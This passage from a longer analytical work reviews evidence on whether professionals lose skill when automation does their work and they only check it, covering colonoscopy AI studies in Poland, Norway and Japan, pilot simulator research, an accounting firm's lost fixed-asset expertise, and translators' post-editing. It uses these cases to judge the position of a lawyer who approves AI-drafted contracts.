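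After the MAX investigation, House members introduced a bill to penalise manufacturers that hid safety-critical information and to ensure that the FAA had the expertise and staff for increasingly complex aircraft, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020). The second proposal suggests that they thought the agency had too little expertise. But an agency can fall short because aircraft have become more complicated, or because it has too few people, without anyone having lost a skill. The MAX would support the erosion argument only if the FAA's engineers had once been able to judge such a system and had lost that ability by delegating. The committee does not claim this in its summary of causes, so the MAX resembles the critics' story but gives it little support.

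Congress passed a certification reform law at the end of 2020. It kept delegation, but it required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA a say over which of their employees act on its behalf. These measures are aimed at missing information and divided loyalty. The Senate committee later noted that the FAA office overseeing Boeing was still investigating undue pressure on the people who do the delegated work.

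### What a manager has that a reviewer of AI output may lack

According to a story told at Marshall, NASA headquarters asked von Braun how reliable a stage of the Saturn rocket was. He telephoned five of his laboratory directors to ask whether the stage would give any trouble. Each said "Nein", and von Braun reported a reliability of 0.99999.

He meant it as a joke about statistics, but it fairly describes how managers approve technical work. Von Braun asked people who had worked on the stage rather than rechecking it himself. He knew their judgement from earlier rockets, and they would have to answer to him if it failed. Marshall also had a custom called "automatic responsibility", under which each laboratory had to raise any problem in its own specialty without being asked. A manager who has all this can still approve work well if his own skills slip a little.

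The lawyer reviewing the oven contract has less to go on. She can ask the software why the cap has no exception, but its answer may be a plausible explanation made up on the spot rather than an account of how the clause was written. She may have spent several months learning where the software tends to go wrong, only for its supplier to replace the underlying model. The software also can't lose a licence or worry about a call from the oven maker, whereas a junior who left out the exception would probably remember the conversation that followed for the rest of his career.

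A firm can run the software on a thousand old contracts and count the missing exceptions, which no manager could do with a subordinate. If the firm repeats the test whenever the model changes, it will have a better record of the software's work than von Braun had of his directors'. The lawyer can use that record to estimate how often an exception will be missing, but she still has to notice when one is missing from the contract she is reviewing.

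Managers also spend much of their time on decisions that depend less on up-to-date technical skill. A manager choosing who should run a laboratory, or which of two faults to fix first, has to understand the field but doesn't have to be able to find the fault. So a company may do well for years under managers who could no longer do their subordinates' jobs. This shouldn't reassure the oven maker much, because the lawyer's main task is to find what is wrong with the draft.

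Managers are probably worse placed than the lawyer to keep their skill in one respect. A promoted engineer may stop looking at designs altogether and spend his days on budgets and appointments, while she reads indemnities every morning. If reading counts as practice, her skill will fade more slowly than managers' experience suggests.

NASA's contract monitors are the closest match to her position, because they judged particular pieces of technical work that other people now did. Their case supports the critics' fear about the next generation of reviewers more than the fear that experienced ones forget. But the skill that NASA lost still existed elsewhere. United Space Alliance employed about 10,000 people, and NASA could phone the engineers in California who understood Crater. If software drafts most contracts for long enough, a law firm that has lost its drafters may find that other firms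 have lost theirs too.

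## Whether doctors lose skill when automation assists them

None of these employers tested whether their engineers could still find faults after they stopped doing technical work. Hospitals have come closer to testing this with colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel. Doctors record what they find each time, and many now use AI software that staff can switch off. If people who rely on automation get worse at working without it, doctors should find less with the software off than they did before they had it.

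### What the doctor does and what the software adds

The doctor, an endoscopist, passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the patient's large bowel, then draws it slowly back while watching the lining on a monitor. She is looking for small growths called polyps. Some, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so doctors remove them.

Doctors miss about a quarter of adenomas in a single examination, according to research cited in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025). Some of the missed adenomas never come into view, and others appear on the screen but the doctor doesn't recognise them. Computer-aided detection can help with the second problem by analysing the video live and drawing a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor still steers the camera and decides whether each box contains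 a polyp or harmless lining.

The usual measure of a doctor's performance in colonoscopy is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of procedures in which she finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the rate also depends on who the patients are. In the Polish study described below, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. At those rates, a doctor with 60 older patients and 40 younger ones would score about 27%. If the numbers were reversed, she would score about 23% with the same skill.

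Doctors usually find more during a colonoscopy when the software is on. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the detection rate was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without it. These trials measured the joint performance of doctor and software, so they don't show how doctors who have got used to the software perform when it is turned off.

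### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) was the first study of this question in routine practice. It covered four Polish centres that began using computer-aided detection in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared unaided examinations from about three months before the software arrived with unaided examinations from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

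The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. Before they had the software, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, with the software off, the figure was 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4%, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The researchers then adjusted for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, and for which doctor did the examination. After these adjustments, the odds of finding an adenoma (the chance of finding one divided by the chance of not finding one) were 31% lower after the software arrived, with an odds ratio of 0.69 and an interval of 0.53 to 0.89.

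A comment reproduced by Healthcare in Europe (2025) called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, more cautiously classed it as a "signal", meaning a finding from a single study or a weak design that needs further testing.

The caution is justified, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from the effects of anything else that changed that winter. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with the software on. The waiting-list patients may have differed from the autumn's patients in ways that nobody recorded.

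The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so its detection rate should have been higher. But its median age was 59 rather than 62, which should have lowered the rate. The researchers adjusted for age only by dividing patients into those under 60 and those 60 or over, so the adjustment did not distinguish a patient of 61 from one of 80. Zhou thinks some differences between the groups probably remained after the adjustments.

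Zhou also points out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. If they hurried more in the second period, they would have found fewer adenomas even with the same skills.

After the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used it and 22.4% when they didn't, compared with 28.4% before it arrived. The results with the software on don't settle whether the doctors lost skill. Their skill may have fallen, with the software making up about half of the loss. Or the winter's patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered both rates, and the software may have added a few points when it was on.

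The fall also varied between centres and between doctors. Detection fell by 12.1 percentage points, from 39.7%, at the centre with the highest starting rate, and by less than one point at the centre with the lowest. It fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, though the change among the men could be due to chance. Doctors who start with the best results may lose the most skill, but a group that has had an unusually good autumn will tend to do worse in the winter anyway. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the large falls at the best centres.

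### Forgetting or not looking as hard

Even if the software caused the whole fall, the doctors may still have had the skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such support become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on. A doctor used to waiting for the software to draw a box may keep waiting for one when the software is off.

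This is a more plausible explanation than loss of skill through disuse. The doctors were still performing unaided colonoscopies, about 34 each in the second period, and only three months had passed. The researchers argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in so short a time. They use this argument to rule out an unrelated drift in skill, but it also counts against the idea that the doctors forgot how to recognise an adenoma.

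A doctor who has stopped searching the edges of the screen might start again if someone pointed this out, but one who can no longer recognise a flat adenoma would need retraining. The Polish figures can't show whether the doctors needed a reminder or retraining.

Budzyń and colleagues also argue that earlier trials may have overstated the software's benefit. Many of those trials compared examinations with the software on and off, and the doctors may have already got worse at working without it. Zhou replies that nobody can tell if this happened without checking whether the doctors in each trial's unaided group had been using the software. The same problem could affect any test of an automated aid on people who use it every day, because their unaided work may no longer be a fair baseline.

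### The Norwegian trial

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics who worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. Each doctor aimed to perform at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The researchers analysed 5,013 colonoscopies that the doctors performed between November 2021 and June 2025. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

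Six of the doctors were experienced, having performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other seven had performed between 100 and 1,000. The researchers measured the percentage of examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. They had expected both groups to improve with the software and to keep that improvement after they stopped using it.

| Doctors | Before the software | With it | After its removal | Odds ratio, after against before |
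|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software, but the trial showed no lasting gain or loss in either group. For the inexperienced doctors, the odds ratio, which adjusts for which doctor performed each examination, is close to 1. Their overall rate still rose from 31.9% to 36.3% because three of the doctors with lower rates performed only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, so those with higher rates made up more of the total.

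The small drop among the experienced doctors may be partly due to a change in their patients. In the last phase they saw fewer people returning for check-ups, often after earlier polyps, and these patients are roughly twice as likely to have a polyp as those who come in with symptoms. Based on the trial's figures for each type of patient, the change in the mix of patients would account for about half of the drop. Rates fell for three of the six doctors over the trial and rose for the other three.

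The trial had no comparison group of doctors who worked through the same months without using the software. The inexperienced doctors were also still learning, and their last phase came on average about 17 months after their first. They may have lost some skill by relying on the software and gained as much from ordinary practice, which would have left their rate about the same.

The main problem with the evidence on experienced doctors is that the software didn't help them. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked it or been reluctant to use it effectively. Doctors who paid little attention to the boxes had no reason to miss them afterwards. The results show that six experienced doctors could spend several months with the software without clear harm, but they don't show that a doctor who relied on it would be equally safe.

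### Whether the two results conflict

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in bowel cancer detection, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. It cites a study that found lower unaided detection and a trial that found no change, but these results differ less than the word "inconsistent" suggests.

| | Polish study | Norwegian trial, experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
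| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
| Unaided examinations, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,075 and 1,045 |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma or cancer of any size | A polyp of at least 5 mm, judged by eye |
| Use of the software during the later examinations | On other days | None |
| Odds ratio, after against before | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The two intervals overlap. The Norwegian rate started at 28.3%, and its interval is consistent with a final rate between about 23% and 31%. A fall as large as the six points in Poland is therefore unlikely for these doctors, but a fall of four points is plausible and would also fit the Polish results. The trial was too small to rule out a loss that would matter to patients.

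The studies also used different measures. The Norwegian one excludes anything under 5 millimetres, so a doctor who starts to overlook very small adenomas will score lower only on the Polish one. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed. These were rare enough that a real drop in detection could have gone unnoticed, but the result fits the idea that the Polish doctors mostly missed small adenomas.

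The most important difference is when the researchers tested the doctors. The Polish doctors worked unaided on some days while still using the software on others, whereas doctors in the Norwegian trial had stopped using it permanently. Pedersen and colleagues think the loss may be temporary and fade once people stop using the software, which would reconcile the two results. One would expect a temporary loss if the Polish doctors had merely stopped looking as hard.

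The lawyer who approves contracts is more like the Polish doctors. She uses her software every day, and the firm needs her to notice the missing exception while she is still using it. Even if her judgement would recover after a few months back at drafting, that would be little help to the oven maker.

### Three years in Japan

Like the Polish study, a Japanese study led by Taishi Okumura followed doctors who continued to use the software in only some examinations, but it lasted three years. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), it covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. Doctors who already had detection rates of at least 25% continued to improve in their unaided examinations, while those with lower rates showed no significant change.

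An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), called this "the first robust evidence" that long-term use does not deskill doctors, but noted that the study took place at a single centre and that the research team included developers of the software. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. Suppose a doctor would have gained five points from practice alone, but gained only three because she relied on the software. Her record would show an improvement even though the software had slowed her learning.

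Other researchers reexamined the Japanese data in a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026). They noticed that doctors had found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often with the software off, and had found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. They suggest that the software may distract doctors from dangerous growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones.

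That would be alarming, but invasive cancers are often large and hard to overlook, so the twofold difference may instead mean that more patients in the unaided group had cancer to begin with. The researchers matched the two groups on recorded characteristics but did not assign patients at random. If the unaided group did have more cancer, the matching was inadequate, and the reassuring results about unaided skill are less secure too.

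The letter also raises a problem for all of these studies. Doctors with high detection rates may prevent cancer because they search the whole bowel carefully, and the rate is a sign of that care. Software can increase the rate by pointing out tiny adenomas without making anyone more careful, so a doctor's detection rate could stay high while their care declined.

A stronger study would follow doctors who got the software and doctors who didn't over the same months. Researchers have made this comparison on a large scale, but for examinations with the software available. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* reports that the odds of finding an adenoma rose by 22% at sites that received the software, compared with sites that did not. The same comparison, limited to examinations with the software off, would be much better evidence about deskilling than any of the Polish,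 Norwegian or Japanese results.

### Doctors who learned with the software

Critics worry more about beginners, who might never learn to find polyps without the software's on-screen boxes, than about experienced doctors, who learned without them. Orzeszko and colleagues tested this in a hospital in Poland with six new endoscopists, three of whom had trained with the software and three without it. All six had to complete at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers then reviewed the first 1,000 unaided examinations that each performed after training.

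When working without the software, the doctors who had trained with it found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the other doctors. They also found more growths of a flatter kind that is easy to miss. They seem to have spent about a minute longer on the inspection, although inspection times were missing for 38% of patients. Orzeszko and colleagues think that the frequent alerts, including the false ones, taught the trainees to examine the bowel thoroughly.

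The study included 6,000 patients, but its evidence about training comes from comparing three doctors with three others. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. With differences that large, two groups of three could easily end up five points apart by chance. The trainees may also have had different mentors, and the researchers had no record of how well the trainees detected adenomas during training.

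The result is still some evidence that learning with automation doesn't have to leave people unable to work without it. But the trainees learned by doing examinations, not by approving the software's. They guided the camera themselves hundreds of times, with a supervisor present, and had to judge whether each alert was right. The younger lawyer who has only ever read finished drafts has had much less practice.

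### What practice alone does for a doctor

Evidence from colonoscopy without software gives only limited support to the idea that doing the work keeps a professional's judgement sound, which the argument against approval roles depends on. In the first phase of the Norwegian trial, before anyone had used the software, the inexperienced doctors found polyps in a larger percentage of examinations than the experienced ones. Pedersen and colleagues cite another study in which trainees detected more adenomas than consultants did.

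This doesn't mean that experience makes doctors worse. The two Norwegian groups saw different patients, and the newer doctors may have overestimated the size of small polyps and so counted more of them. The newer doctors also seem to have spent slightly longer on the inspection. In the Polish study, doctors who had been out of medical school longer had slightly lower detection rates, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

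Experienced doctors also differ greatly from one another. Before the software arrived, the six in Norway had rates ranging from 11.6% to 37.3%. Differences between their patients must explain some of that gap, but it is several times larger than the fall that Budzyń and colleagues reported. All six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies, so a simple lack of practice doesn't explain it either. Some professionals may do a job for decades without becoming very good at noticing what matters in it, so an employer can't assume that continued practice will make their checking reliable.

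### How close this is to approving work

A doctor who uses software during a colonoscopy does much more than approve its work. She performs the whole examination and has to bring every part of the bowel into view, and the software can mark only what she shows it. She also looks at the parts of the screen that the software has not marked. A closer medical equivalent to the lawyer's job would be reading and approving a report written by a machine that had also performed the examination.

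Studies that find no loss of skill are weak evidence that people who give up the work altogether would keep theirs, because the doctors studied still did much of the work themselves. The Norwegian doctors performed colonoscopies throughout the trial, so it can't show how five years of only reading a machine's reports would have affected their skill.

A real loss of skill would be more informative, because it would show that people can get worse at unaided work even while they still do much of it. But if the Polish doctors only stopped looking as hard, their results would not show how much worse they would become with less practice. A reviewer who has stopped doing the work might get no worse than they did, or might also lose the underlying skill.

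Like a lawyer checking a draft, a doctor looking for an adenoma on a screen has to notice something wrong in what is in front of her. The Polish study is therefore a warning that doctors may lose the ability to notice errors, as well as the ability to do the work. It differs from experiments that Sánchez describes, in which radiologists followed wrong AI advice about mammograms, because the Polish doctors' results fell when the software was giving them no advice.

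## Whether pilots, accountants and translators lose skill

The doctors had used their software for a few months or, in Japan, for three years. Airline pilots have worked in highly automated cockpits since the 1980s, and some accountants and translators handed much of their work to software long before chatbots could draft contracts. If skill wears away slowly, the loss has had more time to appear in these occupations. Some people in these jobs also do less of the work themselves than a doctor who steers her own camera, so their position is closer to the lawyer's.

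### What pilots still do

On a modern airliner, an autopilot can move the controls and an autothrottle can set the engines' power. A flight director calculates how to steer and displays instructions that a pilot can follow even with the autopilot off. The flight management computer stores the route, which the pilots enter in advance, and guides the aircraft along it. Another system monitors the instruments and warns of faults.

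Pilots are supposed to check the flight computer's work. If it calculates a new point to begin the descent, for example, they compare it with a rough calculation of their own. They also watch the flight as it happens and take turns landing, so their job is further from pure approval than that of a lawyer who receives a finished draft.

Many airlines let pilots turn the automation off for practice. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that some pilots still avoid flying by hand because they fear setting off the alerts that airlines use to monitor flight data.

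### Steering the aircraft and keeping track of it

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. They flew arrivals, approaches and aborted landings with different parts of the automation switched off. A second pilot beside them did what they asked but did not point out their mistakes.

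When the pilots flew arrivals without the autopilot or flight director, they left their assigned course once in 48 attempts and their assigned altitude five times. They had more trouble holding speed during aborted landings, straying by more than 10 knots in 12 of 32 attempts in one hand-flown condition and 2 of 32 in the other. Casner and colleagues considered these skills a little rusty but mostly intact.

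Navigation went much worse. All 16 pilots had learned to navigate by radio beacons early in their training, but none had kept up the practice. With the computer off, 15 found the first beacon without difficulty. Later, four failed to set the final course printed on the chart, seven were off by two miles or more in judging where to abandon the landing, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning it. Three went below the minimum altitude. Four read out an altitude they had to descend to and then didn't descend. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

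The pilots still knew how to use the equipment, but they had stopped checking where they were and what had to happen next. Without the computer, a pilot has to build a mental picture of the flight and keep updating it, which Casner described to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work".

The researchers also made three instruments give false readings, after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally have alerted the pilots.

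| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who compared other instruments | Pilots who identified the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 |
| Heading was wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 |
| Airspeed was wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 |

*Out of 16 pilots*

This part of the experiment comes closest to verification, because the researchers specified the errors and then watched whether pilots found them. Nearly every pilot noticed something odd, but several did not make the comparison that would have located the fault. All five pilots who failed to compare altimeters strayed from their altitude. Almost all the pilots eventually worked out that the airspeed was wrong, but by then 15 of the 16 had flown the aircraft close to a stall.

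The lawyer's work is much more like a pilot's navigation and fault-finding than like steering, and she has no physical skill that could survive while her judgement fades. She may also find it harder than the pilots did to notice a problem, because nothing on the page shows that an exception is missing, whereas a pilot can see an altimeter lagging.

The difference between steering and thinking fits the older finding by Arthur and colleagues that mental skills fade more than physical ones. It also fits a 1971 experiment, cited by Casner and colleagues, in which people learned to fly on instruments and then stopped for four months. They kept the hand skills they had learned well but lost much of their memory for procedures.

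Casner and colleagues tested their pilots only once, so nobody knows how well the same people navigated before they had the computer. Some of them may always have made these mistakes. The steering and navigation tests also had different pass marks, and it is hard to compare straying 300 feet from an altitude with setting the wrong course. Eleven of the pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off, though only two also turned off the flight director, while none practised navigating with the beacons. Navigation may therefore have suffered more partly because the pilots had practised it less.

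### Whether watching closely keeps a pilot in practice

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their thoughts were elsewhere 20% of the time with the navigation computer and 5% of the time without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots.

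Casner and colleagues suggest that the weaker pilots had stopped routinely following the flight while the computer handled it. On this view, people can maintain a skill by watching an automated system, but only if they think through what the system is doing.

The evidence for this is thin because it comes from a correlation among 16 pilots. A pilot who was tired that day might have daydreamed more and navigated worse, no matter how closely he usually followed the computer. The researchers doubt how well people can keep their attention on a system that rarely fails.

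Ordinary refresher training did not obviously help either. Pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings did no better with the three faults. Casner and colleagues think the training may cover a few familiar failures without teaching pilots how to approach an unfamiliar one.

### Recent practice and long experience

Research on hand flying gives some reason to worry that a lawyer who drafted contracts for many years could forget how, even if the lawyer's firm assumes otherwise.

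Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, had 66 Boeing 737 pilots fly a difficult approach in a simulator and then abort the landing. They flew on one engine, in cloud and a crosswind, without the autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. Their commercial experience ranged from 500 to 17,900 hours, but total hours did not predict any measure of performance. The number of approaches they had flown by hand in the past month predicted some measures. It was most clearly linked to how steadily they held their airspeed, accounting for about a fifth of the variation. The research also led to a journal article by Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010), *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience*.

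The pilots had just taken a regular licence check, and none had failed. An examiner still rated the hand flying of 22% of them as tolerable but noticeably weaker than the airline wanted.

When Ebbatson asked the pilots about their own flying, 77% said that operating automated aircraft had made their manual skills worse, so they were more aware of the problem than the argument about false confidence would predict. But pilots can know that their skills have declined without knowing how far. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation, and their flying fell below the standard for an airline transport licence. According to Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, pilots in Gillen's research also rated their skills more highly than their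 performance justified.

A correlation between skill and recent practice doesn't prove that practice preserves skill, because pilots who fly well by hand may enjoy it and do it more often. Ebbatson acknowledged that a pilot's attitude probably affects how often he turns the automation off. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) reduced this problem by comparing pilots whose schedules gave them different amounts of practice. An airline selected 126 of its pilots at random, so the keenest hand-flyers could not volunteer. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a follow-up on the same pilots, describes the four groups.

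| Group | Total flying hours | Years since flight school | Landings in the past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 3,438 | 5.8 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 11,276 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 7,204 | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 14,969 | 24.4 | 3.5 |

*Averages for each group*

The pilots flew a precision approach by hand without the flight director. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots, and which of the two groups a pilot belonged to was the best predictor of accuracy. Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that recent practice predicted performance better than total hours or years since flight school. In the earlier study by Haslbeck and colleagues, seven of 27 long-haul captains exceeded the limits allowed in a licence test, compared with two of 30 short-haul first officers.

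Long-haul pilots land less often because their flights are long, and both groups flew Airbus aircraft with similar automation. The comparison therefore tests the effect of practice more than the effect of automation. This makes it useful for judging approval roles, where the concern is that people stop practising, whatever the reason.

The comparison is flawed because the short-haul pilots flew an A320 simulator and the long-haul pilots flew an A340, a much heavier aircraft. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and Haslbeck and colleagues expect pilots to control both with similar precision, but they accept that the aircraft may explain some of the difference between the groups. In the study of 57 pilots, the first officers' latest simulator sessions had also included more hand flying than the captains' had.

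These results probably differ from the finding that hand skills survive because the researchers measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an altitude, while the others measured how closely and smoothly pilots followed a path. A pilot can lose some precision and still stay within broad limits. In the research on pilots, the evidence about recent practice is best for hand skills, which the lawyer needs least. We can't learn much from the precision tests about judgement, which matters more to her.

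### An accounting firm that gave up its software

Accountants who send out reports produced by software are closer to the lawyer's position. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied a Northern European firm with nearly 1,000 employees, part of which did other companies' accounts. They had set out to study automation in general and found the loss of skill by accident.

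It concerned fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of things a company keeps for years. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. In its own accounts it writes off €10,000 a year, but the tax rules let it write off a quarter of the remaining value each year. After two years the machine is worth €80,000 in the accounts and €56,250 for tax. The accountant must track the €23,750 difference, and similar ones for the client's other machines. A mismatch that builds up over several years is hard to trace. The tax authorities in the firm's country gave little practical guidance, so accountants learned mostly by doing the work.

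For seven years, a program that used fixed rules and no machine learning did most of the task for the accountants. The firm then replaced it with a less automated program to simplify its computer systems. Three experienced accountants told the researchers that they were struggling to do the work without the old program. One, who had been at the firm for 15 years, was unsure how to do the task. Another accountant said that when the work is automated, you don't "really start to contemplate the deep origin of things".

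In an article for RealKM (2024), a site about knowledge management, the researchers say that a client discovered the problem when it found errors in reports the accountants had prepared manually. The firm had to hire the program's supplier to correct the errors because its own staff no longer knew enough. The accountants then slowly relearned the job by doing it.

The client found errors that its accountants had missed, but these were errors in the accountants' own work. Nobody tested whether the accountants could have caught the program's mistakes during the seven years they relied on it, or counted how many it made.

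### How reliance on the program fed itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues base their explanation on a pattern that management writers call "shifting the burden". When a problem has a quick remedy and a slow one, people choose the quick one. Because it works, they neglect the slow one until they can no longer use it. The researchers give the example of a tired person who drinks coffee instead of sleeping properly and comes to need more coffee.

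At the accounting firm, accountants had to produce complicated reports while clients waited. The program could produce a report at once, while learning to do the calculation took much longer. Each time the accountants used the program, they relieved the immediate pressure but lost a chance to learn. As their knowledge declined, working without the program became harder, so they had more reason to use it.

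The researchers add complacency to this loop. As staff and managers relied on the program, they became more confident that nothing was wrong. The accountants then paid less attention to what the program was doing, did less to maintain their own competence, and checked its output less carefully. This eroded their skill, and neither they nor their managers necessarily noticed.

Losing the skill of careful assessment would matter most for someone whose job is to approve work. This loss is hard to test for, because automation bias, or trusting a program too much, can also cause missed errors without any loss of skill. But the accountants' trouble continued after the program was gone, so too much trust in it can't be the whole explanation.

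### What one firm can show

The case is good evidence that professionals can lose the ability to do a task they are responsible for, and that a firm may not notice for years. It doesn't show how often this happens, because firms where people switched the software off and carried on as before are unlikely to become case studies. An earlier conference paper, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), seems to describe the same firm, so it doesn't count as a second example.

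The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people, including some from the program's supplier and an accounting association. They avoided suggesting the idea of lost skill until the accountants raised it. But they had no test results from before the program arrived, so they relied on what people remembered. The accountants were also getting used to a new system, which may have caused some of their difficulties.

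Some of the staff may never have had the skill. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues use "skill erosion" to cover knowledge that people fail to develop as well as knowledge they lose. One accountant with some fixed-asset duties had been at the firm for only five years and joined when the program was already doing the work, while the 15-year veteran had worked there since before the firm began using it.

### Auditors and their decision aids

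Auditors are closer to an approval role than pilots or these accountants, since they examine accounts that others have prepared and sign an opinion on them. Many use decision aids, which are programs that support their judgement. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite several studies of auditors, including one from 2008 by Dowling and others, as suggesting that relying heavily on such programs can weaken the skills of even very experienced auditors.

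The theory of "technology dominance" tries to explain when this happens. It holds that people rely most on a decision-aid program when the task is complex, they know the program well, and it suits the way they think, and that the program then takes over the detailed work that would have maintained their expertise. If this is right, the program's design matters. An auditor who has to list the risks in a company's accounts before seeing the program's list gets some practice, while one who only ticks items on a ready-made list gets very little.

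The theory would apply easily to the lawyer, who knows her software well and uses it on complicated contracts. But Rinta-Kahila and colleagues say that few studies have measured how far reliance leads to a loss of skill. They also criticise earlier research for concentrating on single factors, such as task complexity, instead of tracing how the loss develops inside an organisation.

### Translators who correct machine drafts

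Well before generative AI arrived, as machine translation improved, much of translators' work moved from writing translations to correcting the machine's drafts, a job known as post-editing. This is the change that critics of approval roles fear. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) treats the shift as a precedent for what is now happening to programmers and other freelancers.

A post-editor has to compare the draft with the original, because a wrong translation can still read well. Suppose a German contract allows the buyer to cancel "frühestens" on 31 March, which means on that date or later, and the machine writes "by 31 March at the latest". The translation turns the earliest cancellation date into a deadline, and the post-editor can find the error only by checking the German.

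This makes post-editing much like the lawyer's job, except that the translator can check the draft against the original text, while the lawyer has no correct contract to compare hers with. Post-editors also correct mistakes instead of only accepting or rejecting the draft. They still have to understand both languages well, so they may keep much of their skill even if they rarely translate a whole page themselves.

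Rajpal believes that translators lose skill through disuse, because they now spend their time removing a machine's errors instead of doing the writing that once built their skill. But the paper does not measure this loss. Its evidence about translation concerns pay and the content of the job. Clients pay less for post-editing a machine's draft than for translation from scratch, although correcting a fluent but inaccurate draft can take more care. In interviews for a study still in preparation, freelancers in other fields likewise said that clients generate the text themselves and pay people less to repair it.

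Lower pay is weak evidence of whether translators have become worse at translating or at finding errors. Clients may pay less because they think corrections are easy, and Rajpal cites research in which people paid less for AI-assisted work even when its quality was the same. Pay could still affect the quality of the checking. If the best translators leave, or those who remain have to hurry to earn a living, more errors will get through even if no individual translator has lost skill.

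To measure a loss of skill, researchers would have to test post-editors twice, with some years of post-editing in between. Each time, the post-editors would translate a new text without the machine and correct a machine draft with known errors. Comparing them with translators who still wrote their own translations would show whether correcting drafts had kept the post-editors in practice.

### Following the same people into an approval role

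Long experience gave pilots and accountants limited protection against losing skill, which should worry the lawyer's firm. Total flying hours were a poor guide to how well pilots flew by hand, and an accountant with 15 years at her firm could become unsure of a basic task. In both occupations, the weakness became clear only when someone took the automation away. Translation shows how a profession can move from writing to checking, but we can't tell from Rajpal's evidence whether translators fit the same pattern.

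None of these researchers tested the same people before and after a move into a job that consisted only of approving work. The studies of pilots compared different pilots or tested one group once. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed some of the accountants three times between 2016 and 2020, all after the program was gone.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reviews the research on pilots and colonoscopy and finds that none of it isolates whether a change in someone's practice alters their later ability to find errors unaided. It proposes a study that would record what work people still do and test them repeatedly.

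Until someone does such a study, evidence from these occupations can only suggest what might happen to a person who stops doing the work completely. Even the long-haul first officers in the Airbus study, who had the least practice of any group, landed an aircraft about twice a month, while the lawyer may not draft a single contract in a year.

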